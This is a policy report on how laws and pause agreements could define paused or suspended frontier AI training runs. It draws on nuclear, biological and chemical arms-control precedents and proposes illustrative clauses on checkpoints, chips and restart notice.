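Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that most easily sustains a chain reaction. Iran was developing gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed. They can produce fuel for a power station or, with further enrichment, material for a bomb.

In October 2003, Iran told France, Germany and the United Kingdom that it would suspend enrichment. MEMRI, an institute that monitors Middle Eastern media, quotes Iran as calling the suspension "a confidence-building gesture". The statement, known as the Tehran Declaration, left the IAEA to define enrichment activities and did not list any.

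The two sides soon disagreed about centrifuge parts. Making parts does not enrich uranium, so Iran could keep making them and still claim that enrichment had stopped. But a larger stock of parts would let Iran enrich uranium faster once the suspension ended. In February 2004, Iran agreed to extend the suspension to the manufacture, assembly and testing of centrifuges and their parts. Some workshops kept producing parts, and in June Iran announced that it would resume production.

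The IAEA's governing board complained that Iran's suspension "fell significantly short" of what the agency had understood it to cover, according to an IAEA report that November. The three European governments conceded that they had rushed the 2003 deal, according to PBS (2004).

The Additional Protocol already covered centrifuge parts, but only through an annex that requires governments to declare any site that makes centrifuge rotor tubes or assembles centrifuges. Iran had signed the protocol in December 2003 and was applying it voluntarily. It could comply by declaring a workshop, while continuing the work that the Europeans wanted it to stop.

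The three governments and Iran signed a more precise agreement in Paris on 15 November 2004. Iran would suspend "all enrichment related and reprocessing activities", and the text circulated by the IAEA (2004) specified what these were:

- making or importing gas centrifuges and their components;
- assembling, installing, testing or operating centrifuges;
- separating plutonium, or building or running a plant to do so;
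- any testing or production at a uranium conversion plant.

The Europeans wanted this detail because of their experience with the ambiguous Tehran statement, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit. Arab News reported that conversion had been a sticking point in the talks. Conversion plants make the gas that goes into centrifuges, so Iran could have stockpiled gas while its centrifuges were idle.

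The suspension took effect a week later, on 22 November. Diplomats reported that Iran spent the days before the deadline producing more of the gas. An approaching training ban would give AI developers the same reason to do as much training as they could before it began.

Within days, Iran asked to keep 20 centrifuges out of the suspension for research. The request threatened the deal until Iran withdrew the demand, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Drops Key Demand, Agrees to Suspend Nuclear Enrichment*. Twenty machines could have enriched very little uranium, but testing them might have taught Iranian engineers how to run thousands. The Paris list banned testing any number of centrifuges, so Iran needed an exemption, which the Europeans could refuse. Under the 2003 wording, Iran could have tested the machines and argued that research did not count as enrichment.

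Iran told the IAEA on 1 August 2005 that it would resume conversion at its Isfahan plant. It began feeding uranium into the plant on 8 August and removed the remaining IAEA seals on 10 August. The restart took about a week from the announcement, slightly less than the nine days the example developer would need to finish its run.

The Paris definition worked because it covered conversion, so Iran could not plausibly claim that the suspension was still complete. The commitment itself was weak, since the agreement described the suspension as voluntary and tied it to continuing negotiations. A European diplomat told Arms Control Today that the Europeans hoped Iran would eventually dismantle its facilities (*Iran Agrees to Temporarily Suspend Uranium-Enrichment Program*). But Iran had not agreed to dismantle anything, so it still had a usable plant when it decided to restart.

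### North Korea's freeze

Under the Agreed Framework, signed with the United States in October 1994, North Korea promised to freeze its graphite-moderated reactors and "related facilities" within a month. It would dismantle them later, as foreign partners completed two replacement reactors of a different type. The freeze covered one small working reactor, a plant that could extract plutonium from its used fuel, a fuel factory and two larger reactors still under construction. Including the unfinished reactors was like making an AI pause cover planned runs as well as suspended ones.

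IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze with seals and cameras. The IAEA's glossary describes a seal as a "tamper indicating device". It shows inspectors whether someone opened a container or machine while they were away, but it can't stop a government from doing so. About 8,000 used fuel rods stayed in the country, sealed in canisters. North Korea therefore kept both the plutonium in the rods and a plant that could extract it.

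The freeze held at these facilities for eight years. In October 2002, the United States accused North Korea of having a secret programme to enrich uranium, another way to make material for a bomb. The freeze did not name enrichment plants. The Agreed Framework dealt with them only indirectly, by committing North Korea to take steps to carry out an earlier agreement with South Korea that banned them.

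The United States and its partners stopped the fuel oil deliveries they had been making in return for the freeze. That December, North Korea removed the seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors. It restarted the small reactor about two months later and then extracted plutonium from the stored rods.

Naming facilities worked well for the listed sites, because inspectors knew what to watch and noticed the restart immediately, but it gave them no way to find work in other buildings. An AI agreement that froze only a named cluster would likewise give inspectors no way to find training on other clusters.

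The two unfinished reactors deteriorated during the freeze and North Korea never completed them, but it could still use the plutonium in the stored fuel rods. A checkpoint is more like the rods because it doesn't deteriorate if someone maintains the file, although newer models may make it less valuable.

### The 2014 pause on virus experiments

In October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause covered work that officials could reasonably expect to make a virus more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible between them through the air. The government also asked researchers who already had public or private funding to stop voluntarily. The head of a funding agency could exempt research that was urgently needed for public health or national security.

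The pause stopped 21 projects at first, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, later exempted at least 10. Some of the stopped projects aimed to adapt the MERS virus to mice so that scientists could test vaccines and drugs. The definition covered this work because adapting a virus to mice can make it more harmful to a mammal, even if the virus becomes no more dangerous to people.

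The definition depended on the result officials expected from an experiment, and scientists could disagree about that before anyone ran it. The 2023 open letter's "more powerful than GPT-4" test had the same weakness. The funding agency, not the laboratory, granted exemptions, which corrected some of the pause's excesses without ending it. In 2026, by contrast, AI companies granted their own exceptions.

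The pause applied to funding and did not require laboratories to destroy their virus samples. When the government ended it in December 2017 and began reviewing risky projects before funding them, researchers could resume work with the samples they had stored.

### Chemical weapons plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a stricter rule for inactive facilities. It covers any plant designed, built or used to produce chemical weapons at any time since 1 January 1946, even one that has been idle for 50 years.

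Governments that joined had to stop all activity at these plants immediately, except the work needed to close them, and finish closing them within 90 days. Closing a plant means disconnecting its production equipment and utilities, blocking pipes so that no one can add or remove chemicals, and cutting access for heavy vehicles and trains. The original members then had ten years to destroy the plants.

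In exceptional cases, a government could get permission to convert a plant to peaceful use instead. The converted plant had to be no easier to turn back into a weapons factory than an ordinary civilian plant, and inspectors could enter it at any time for ten years after the conversion.

This conversion rule is the closest precedent for repurposable chips. If the example developer used its training cluster to run a chatbot during a pause, the same test would compare that cluster with one built only for chatbots. The developer would fail because of its fast network, but it could pass by removing the fast links between machines while keeping the chips.

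The convention's rule about past use would be much too broad for AI hardware. If every chip that had ever trained a large model counted as a prohibited facility, a government would have to destroy a large share of the machines that now run finished models for users.

### How chips and checkpoints differ

AI chips have far more lawful uses than enrichment plants do. A developer that removed or disabled its chips to meet the IAEA's definition of decommissioned would also shut down its services and any scientific work on the same machines. That would be a lot to give up for a short pause, and the developer would have to rebuild its cluster afterward.

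The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which draws on older treaties, would instead leave chips in use and monitor what they are used for. In the IAEA's terms, every large cluster would resemble an operating plant under inspection, even if its owner had suspended all training.

Mauricio Baker's 2023 study of nuclear arms control's lessons for AI gives this comparison qualified support. He concluded that governments could reduce the difficulties of checking an AI agreement to levels that nuclear inspectors had managed. They would first need to develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing private information, and set up a basic inspection system before they needed a complete one.

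Competition would also put more pressure on an AI pause than it put on Iran and North Korea, which gave up no lead because several other countries had already mastered the work they suspended. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the two countries paused together without enforcing the pause elsewhere, they expect another developer to catch up in perhaps a couple of years. A leading developer would therefore have a growing reason to restart, even if its pause were clearly defined.

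The nuclear comparison is weakest for the checkpoint. IAEA inspectors track nuclear material much as a warehouse tracks its stock, using this formula from the IAEA's glossary:

material unaccounted for = (starting stock + additions − removals) − final stock

If a store starts with 100 fuel rods, receives 20 and ships 30, it should have 90 left. If inspectors count only 88, they know two are missing. This works because a stolen rod is no longer in the store. Copying a checkpoint leaves the original in place, so a count would not reveal the copy.

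Compute records don't solve this problem, because they are far less precise than nuclear material records. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 0.2% when it compares recorded and measured material at an enrichment plant. The European Commission's margin for estimates of training compute is 30%.

Copying also makes deletion hard to confirm. Under rules from the 1960s, the IAEA can stop inspecting nuclear material once it determines that the material is "practicably irrecoverable". Inspectors can sometimes establish this by examining the material, but to establish that a checkpoint is irrecoverable, they would have to rule out a copy on every other disk.

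Nuclear inspectors have a milder version of this difficulty at plants damaged by accidents, where they know which building the essential equipment is in. They need to see this equipment before they can declare a plant decommissioned, but they can't visit many of the places where it stands (Murray, Horton and colleagues, 2023, *Determination of ‘Decommissioned for Safeguards Purposes’ of the Post-Accident Facilities*).

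A checkpoint is more like a stored virus than a reactor, because a laboratory can grow more of the virus from a small sample and send some to another laboratory without losing its own. The 2014 pause controlled the grants, which officials could trace, that paid for the experiments. It did not try to count samples.

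## How could a definition of activity close the gaps?

A definition can close most of the gaps if it doesn't depend on whether training is happening today. It would cover a model from the decision to train it until the end of the whole programme, which includes every later version built from the model's weights. The developer's duties would differ depending on whether a run is planned, under way, paused or abandoned. For a paused run, the most important duty is to give notice before restarting, because the example developer could restart and finish its run between two quarterly reports.

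The clauses below are examples written for this report, and no legislature or treaty body has considered them. They would suit a reporting law with a threshold of 10^26 operations, but a pause agreement would need a stricter version.

### When coverage begins

> **Illustrative clause 1.** If the developer expects the model's running total to exceed 10^26 operations, this law covers the training run from the day the developer records a decision to carry it out or the first day of training, whichever is earlier. A later change of intention does not end coverage.

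California's law does not cover planned runs, and a developer whose only large run is unfinished can end its coverage by giving up its plan. Clause 1 closes both gaps. An approved budget or a reservation of chips would count as a record, so an authority could check the date.

The main drawback of covering planned runs is paperwork for those that never happen, since companies often change their plans. Some might also avoid writing plans down. A simpler rule would start coverage on the first day of training, which is easier to prove, but the authority would not learn about runs still being planned.

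### One total for a model and its descendants

> **Illustrative clause 2.** A model's running total includes all computation used to train it and any earlier model whose weights it contains or started from. A pause, sale or change of name does not reset the total.

A buyer that added 4×10^25 operations to the example checkpoint would then hold a model with a total of 1.02×10^26 operations, no matter who did the earlier training. Splitting the remaining work into short runs would not lower that total.

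The clause could burden many people who work far from the frontier. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models on Hugging Face, and few of their makers could work out the full compute total. Their proposed 15% allowance for fine-tuning would exempt nearly all of them. The limit applies to fine-tuning "in one instance or in the aggregate", so a developer could not avoid it by splitting the work into instalments. For the example checkpoint, 15% is about 9.3×10^24 operations, or a little over two days of training.

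How to count discarded work is more contentious. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that excluding discarded branches from compute totals, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends, would let developers keep much of their work out of oversight. A pause adds to the problem because a shelved branch can look discarded. A definition could treat a branch as discarded only once the developer has deleted its checkpoint.

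The Forum also proposes that developers report only the best variant of each foundation model in a fixed period, such as six months. This would let a developer omit a suspended variant whenever it had a better one, so a rule for paused runs should require developers to report every variant they suspend.

### Duties for each state of a run

> **Illustrative clause 3.** A run becomes suspended once it has stopped for 14 days in a row, or as soon as the developer announces a pause. Until then it counts as running. It becomes abandoned when the developer tells the authority that it will not resume.

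The duties could be as follows:

- **Planned:** the developer gives notice within two weeks of its decision, and before training begins.
- **Running:** it reports the running total every quarter.
- **Suspended:** it files one notice about the stored checkpoint, then confirms each year that nothing has changed.
- **Abandoned:** it has the same duties as for a suspended run until the programme ends.

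The 14-day threshold prevents hardware faults and brief safety stops from triggering notices. A developer would gain nothing by training for an hour every 13 days to avoid suspended status, because a running programme has heavier duties than a suspended one. The drawback is that both sides must track another status. A law could instead require the same quarterly report whatever a programme's status, but a company that had been idle for three years would then file as often as one in the middle of training.

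### How much notice a restart needs

Under the US proposal's quarterly timetable, the example developer could resume just after filing a report and pass 10^26 operations nearly 12 weeks before the next one was due. Periodic reports would have to arrive more often than every nine days to reveal the resumed run before it passed 10^26 operations, or more often than every day and a half if the developer moved the checkpoint to the site with 760,000 H100-equivalents.

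*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal AI law from the American advocacy group ARI, combines quarterly reports with a filing within four business days of a material change. ARI designed these filings to track the automation of AI research, but a law could use the same deadline for restarts. Four business days usually means at most six calendar days, so the authority would learn of the example restart roughly three days before the model crossed the threshold. On the larger site, it could learn of the restart several days after the crossing.

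American drug regulation offers a better model, because it treats inactivity as a formal status with rules for leaving it. A company needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it tests an experimental drug on people. An older edition of the rule, in the Government Printing Office's *Inactive status*, lets the FDA declare a testing programme inactive after two years without new subjects, or after one year with every study on hold. Under the rule in FindLaw's *Inactive status*, studies may resume 30 days after the FDA receives the amended plan, unless the agency clears them sooner or puts them on hold.

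If an AI authority also needed 30 days to review a restart, the minimum advance notice would be:

advance notice = review time − restart time = 30 − 9 = 21 days

On the larger site, the answer is 28.5 days, and hardware bought during a long pause would bring it even closer to 30. It is impossible to predict which chips the developer will use, so the rule should use a restart time of zero and require the full 30 days.

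> **Illustrative clause 4.** After a suspension of more than 90 days, the developer must notify the authority at least 30 days before training resumes. After a shorter suspension, it must notify the authority on the day training resumes. The notice must give the running total, the planned total, the checkpoint and chips the developer will use, and any changes to its safeguards.

The notice needs this detail because asking for it later would take time. The 2024 US proposal gave companies 30 days to answer the government's questions, so under a similar timetable the answers could arrive just as the waiting period ended.

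The 90-day limit exempts short pauses because the authority still has a recent report on the run after a few weeks. After six months, the hardware, the staff and even the owner may have changed. However, an authority would get only about nine days' warning when the example developer resumed after a shorter pause. A law could require 30 days' notice before training resumes after any suspension, but this would have more than doubled OpenAI's two-week pause unless the company had filed the notice before it stopped.

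### Checkpoints and chips

> **Illustrative clause 5.** While a run is suspended, the developer must declare the location and hash of every copy of each checkpoint it keeps, and report any move within seven days. A resumed run must start from a declared checkpoint.

MIRI's draft agreement registers chips but has no similar register for checkpoints. Clause 5 would fill that gap and stop a developer from openly continuing to train from weights it had trained in secret. The clause would make keeping a hidden copy an offence, but it could not reveal one.

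A list of locations would be valuable to a thief, and automatic backups would make it tedious to maintain. The developer could instead send the authority only the hashes and keep the list of locations on its own premises for inspectors.

> **Illustrative clause 6.** Anyone who controls AI chips with a combined theoretical maximum above 10^20 half-precision operations per second, without sparsity, must declare them each year, whether or not they are in use. Chips count together if they are at the same site or can work on the same training run. The controller must give 14 days' notice before moving more than half of them from other work to training.

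The US proposal was unclear about clusters a company already owned and did not specify a number format. Clause 6 settles both points. The example cluster, at about 1.19×10^20, would stay on the register throughout the pause, even if its network were split in two.

The duty to report a change of use is the most burdensome part, because companies move chips between projects within days and might have to file repeatedly. A reporting law could drop this duty and rely on clause 4, which already requires warning before a known run restarts. A pause agreement would need to keep it, because inspectors must also watch for undeclared runs.

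### Affiliates and cloud companies

> **Illustrative clause 7.** Companies under common control count as one developer. The holder of a checkpoint must notify the authority before transferring it, and the checkpoint keeps its running total and status after the transfer. A cloud company must report any customer whose jobs, together with those of its affiliates, could exceed 10^25 training operations in a quarter.

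Under a literal reading of California's law, a developer could transfer a suspended checkpoint to an affiliate and leave neither company covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point to existing legal tools for dealing with this kind of manoeuvre, including common-control tests in banking and similar doctrines in labour and bankruptcy law. They expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier.

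Cloud companies are a harder case. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the current California and New York laws put duties only on model developers. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have covered computing providers. Reports from cloud companies would help an authority spot a run divided among several of them, but customers would lose some confidentiality. A narrower law could leave the duty with developers and let courts disregard any transfer made mainly to avoid it. That would require less paperwork, but courts would probably act only after training had finished.

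### Exemptions for testing and existing services

> **Illustrative clause 8.** Developers may run a suspended model, serve it to users and test its safety without giving notice under clause 4, as long as they do not change its weights or use its output to train another model above the threshold. They may also carry out corrective training that adds no more than 1% to the running total during the suspension. They must record this training and include it in the total.

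OpenAI's exceptions in 2026 depended on the company's own account of why it was training. A limit on the amount of training is easier to check. For the example checkpoint, a 1% limit would allow 6.2×10^23 operations, or nearly four hours on the full cluster.

No percentage will suit every case. Correcting a serious fault might need more than 1%, while a small amount of reinforcement learning could make a model noticeably more capable. The authority could instead approve exceptions one by one, as American funding agencies did during the 2014 pause on virus experiments, though urgent corrections would then have to wait for approval.

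Even under a strict limit on training, a developer can improve a model's results by letting it compute for longer before it answers. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation per answer can replace a roughly hundredfold increase in training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI after training, finds that none of the existing compute-threshold regimes places a duty on inference. A developer could therefore get better work out of a suspended checkpoint without resuming the run. To prevent that, a law would have to regulate how developers use models as well as how they train them.

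### When a programme has ended

> **Illustrative clause 9.** A programme ends when the authority accepts the developer's certificate that it has deleted every copy of every checkpoint. It also ends five years after the last training if the developer has declared the run abandoned. Duties that apply to chips continue.

Under the US proposal, a developer's reporting duty would have ended after seven quarterly statements, even if the checkpoint was still on its disks. Clause 9 requires either deletion or enough time for the checkpoint to lose most of its value.

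The five-year period has a precedent in drug regulation. The eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, lists five years of inactive status as a ground for terminating a drug-testing programme. An old checkpoint would also save its owner almost no compute after five years if better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year. At that rate, a developer could match the example checkpoint after 21 months with about 9×10^24 operations of new training, which would take just over two days on the same cluster. After five years, matching it would take about 2.6×10^23 operations, or an hour and a half.

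The calculation depends on algorithms continuing to improve at that rate. If a pause also restricted research on algorithms, the checkpoint would hold its value for longer, and a time limit would be a poor way to end the duty.

Deletion is the more decisive test, but nobody can fully verify it, and a company may have good reasons to keep old weights, such as studying a model that behaved badly. The five-year route lets such a company leave the regime without deleting them.

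### The example run under these clauses

The example developer stops on day 15, leaves its chips idle for six months and transfers the checkpoint to an affiliate that wants to finish the run.

| Day | Event | Result under the clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Before day 1 | The developer approves the run | It files notice of a planned run |
| 15 | It stops training and announces a pause | The run is suspended; the developer declares 6.2×10^25 operations and the checkpoint's hash and locations |
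| 15 to 195 | The chips sit idle | The chips stay on the register; quarterly reports on the run stop |
| 195 | The checkpoint goes to the affiliate | The developer gives notice before the transfer; the affiliate takes on the full total and files its restart notice |
| 225 | The 30 days end | The affiliate may resume training, and quarterly reports begin again |
| 234 | The model passes 10^26 operations | The authority has known about the restart for 39 days |

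If the affiliate resumed training on day 195 without notice, it would break the law that day, so the authority could act before the model passed the 10^26 threshold.

### A stricter version for a pause agreement

Vague wording does little harm in a reporting law, but in a pause agreement it could stop harmless work or let someone finish a model the agreement was meant to prevent. The agreement's central rule should therefore depend on facts inspectors can check, not on the developer's intentions.

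> **Illustrative clause for a pause agreement.** Without written approval, no one may change a model's weights if its running compute total exceeds the agreed limit or the change would push it over. This applies to new, resumed and later-stage training, including runs that began before the agreement took effect.

The last sentence removes the uncertainty in MIRI's draft about whether an unfinished checkpoint counts as an AI "created" before the agreement. The clause names the kinds of work it covers, as the list of activities in Iran's 2004 suspension did.

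| Point | Reporting law | Pause agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for coverage | Developer's recorded plan and expected total | The model's actual total and any training that would take it over the limit |
| Short interruptions | Still count as running for 14 days | No training above the limit from the first day |
| Restart | Allowed after notice unless another law forbids it | Forbidden until inspectors approve; no answer means no |
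| Checkpoint | Developer declares locations and hashes | Inspectors also check the stored copies |
| Idle chips | Yearly declaration above 10^20 operations per second | Continuous monitoring, with a lower limit |
| Corrective training | Up to 1% without prior notice | Approval needed above the limit |
| End of the programme | Deletion or five years | Deletion confirmed as far as inspectors can; no automatic expiry |

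### Triggers based on the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of individual models. Their sample wording covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

A company that suspended one run would normally stay covered, because it would still be spending heavily on other work. If the example developer had instead passed $1 billion in 2026 and then stopped nearly all its research, it would stay covered through 2027 because of its 2026 spending. Its coverage would end in January 2028, even if it still had the checkpoint.

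Their approach would deal well with a stored model while coverage lasted. They suggest regular disclosures about dangerous abilities in any system a developer is "training, storing, or deploying". The authority would not have to decide whether a resumed model was new, or how to count training that a developer repeats from an earlier checkpoint. They list the counting problem among the difficulties of compute thresholds.

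The weakness is that a small company could buy the checkpoint and finish the run without coming near $1 billion. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that training a model with 10^26 operations costs around $100 million. At that price, the remaining 38% of the example run would cost about $38 million.

ARI's blueprint covers a developer only if it has trained, or begun to train, a model at 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The definition includes a model "undergoing training intended to use" that much compute, but a suspended model is arguably not undergoing training. Even if a suspended model counts, a company that stopped all training would fail the spending test after a year. It could then spend $38 million to finish the run and pass 10^26 without meeting the spending test.

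Spending therefore works better as an additional trigger than as a requirement. A law could cover every developer above a certain budget and also anyone who holds a checkpoint from a covered run.

### Triggers based on capability

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. A suspended model would automatically stop being covered once it fell more than a year behind. If every leading developer paused, the standard would stop rising and the model would stay covered, which is what a pause agreement would need.

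But a half-trained model is hard to place on such a scale. It may score poorly only because it hasn't had post-training, and a few more days of work could change the result. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a trigger based on dangerous abilities would give companies a reason not to look for them. A company with a suspended checkpoint could leave it untested.

ARI would start with a compute-based definition and have the regulator adopt a capability-based one later, with help from government testers. For a paused programme, capability tests would be most useful for shortening the duties. A developer could ask the authority to test an old checkpoint and release it from clause 9 early if openly available models were clearly more capable.

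### Would this burden small developers?

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that compute thresholds impose little burden because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. OpenAI had several runs under way at once in the summer of 2026, so each company probably does more runs now, but a run of 10^26 operations is still far beyond what a university or small business can carry out.

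The reply is weaker for a pause agreement with a low limit. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a threshold of 10^24 operations as the most cautious choice but warns that it may create unnecessary burdens. More developers would also cross any fixed threshold as hardware gets cheaper. Clauses 2 and 6 would affect these developers most, since both require records from people who may never have planned a large run. An agreement could reduce this burden with simple forms and publicly funded help, but could not remove it without leaving small clusters unmonitored.

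### Would it discourage voluntary pauses?

A company that stops a run voluntarily would have to declare its checkpoint and might have to wait 30 days to restart, while a competitor that never stopped would face no delay. Managers might therefore keep a questionable run going, or pause for only 89 days when they need longer.

Clauses 3 and 4 reduce this problem by making reports less frequent during a pause and by exempting short pauses from the wait. A developer can also file its restart notice while still fixing whatever caused the pause. If it knows the restart date a month ahead, it loses no time. The delay would matter most when a developer solved its problem unexpectedly early, and the authority could shorten the wait then, as the FDA can.

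Under a pause agreement, the incentive is stronger because approval may never come. A company that expected such an agreement might finish its run early instead of suspending it. Clearer definitions would not prevent that, so negotiators would have to apply the limit from the day they announced it, or keep the interval before it took effect shorter than the likely restart times.

### Is compute still worth counting?

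Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) argues that training compute is a poor guide to risk. Cohere has an interest in the question because it develops AI models, but its examples are sound. Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters outperformed the older Falcon model, which has 180 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan make a similar point about OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024. It beat many larger models at coding and mathematics, though it was almost certainly below the usual compute threshold.

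*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using compute, though imperfect, as a filter to decide which models deserve closer scrutiny. It also cites research finding that better algorithms have had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports that some researchers would combine compute with other measures. These researchers argue that the link between compute and performance is an observed pattern and not a scientific law, which limits how well compute can stand in for risk.

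Better algorithms cause a problem after a long pause because they could let a developer match the model it first planned without ever reaching 10^26 operations. The example developer originally needed another 3.8×10^25 operations to finish. If it waited a year and its methods became three times as efficient, about 1.3×10^25 might be enough, assuming the improvements worked on an old checkpoint. It would then finish in about three days with a running total of 7.5×10^25.

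The illustrative clauses would still cover this restart, because coverage depends on the total the developer originally expected and does not end when the developer lowers its target. They would not cover a new run planned from the start at 7.5×10^25. To cover such a run, the authority would have to lower the threshold as algorithms improved. If the threshold fell threefold each year, it would drop from 10^26 to about 3.7×10^24 after three years, and the law would start to cover many of the smaller developers that the original threshold was meant to exempt.
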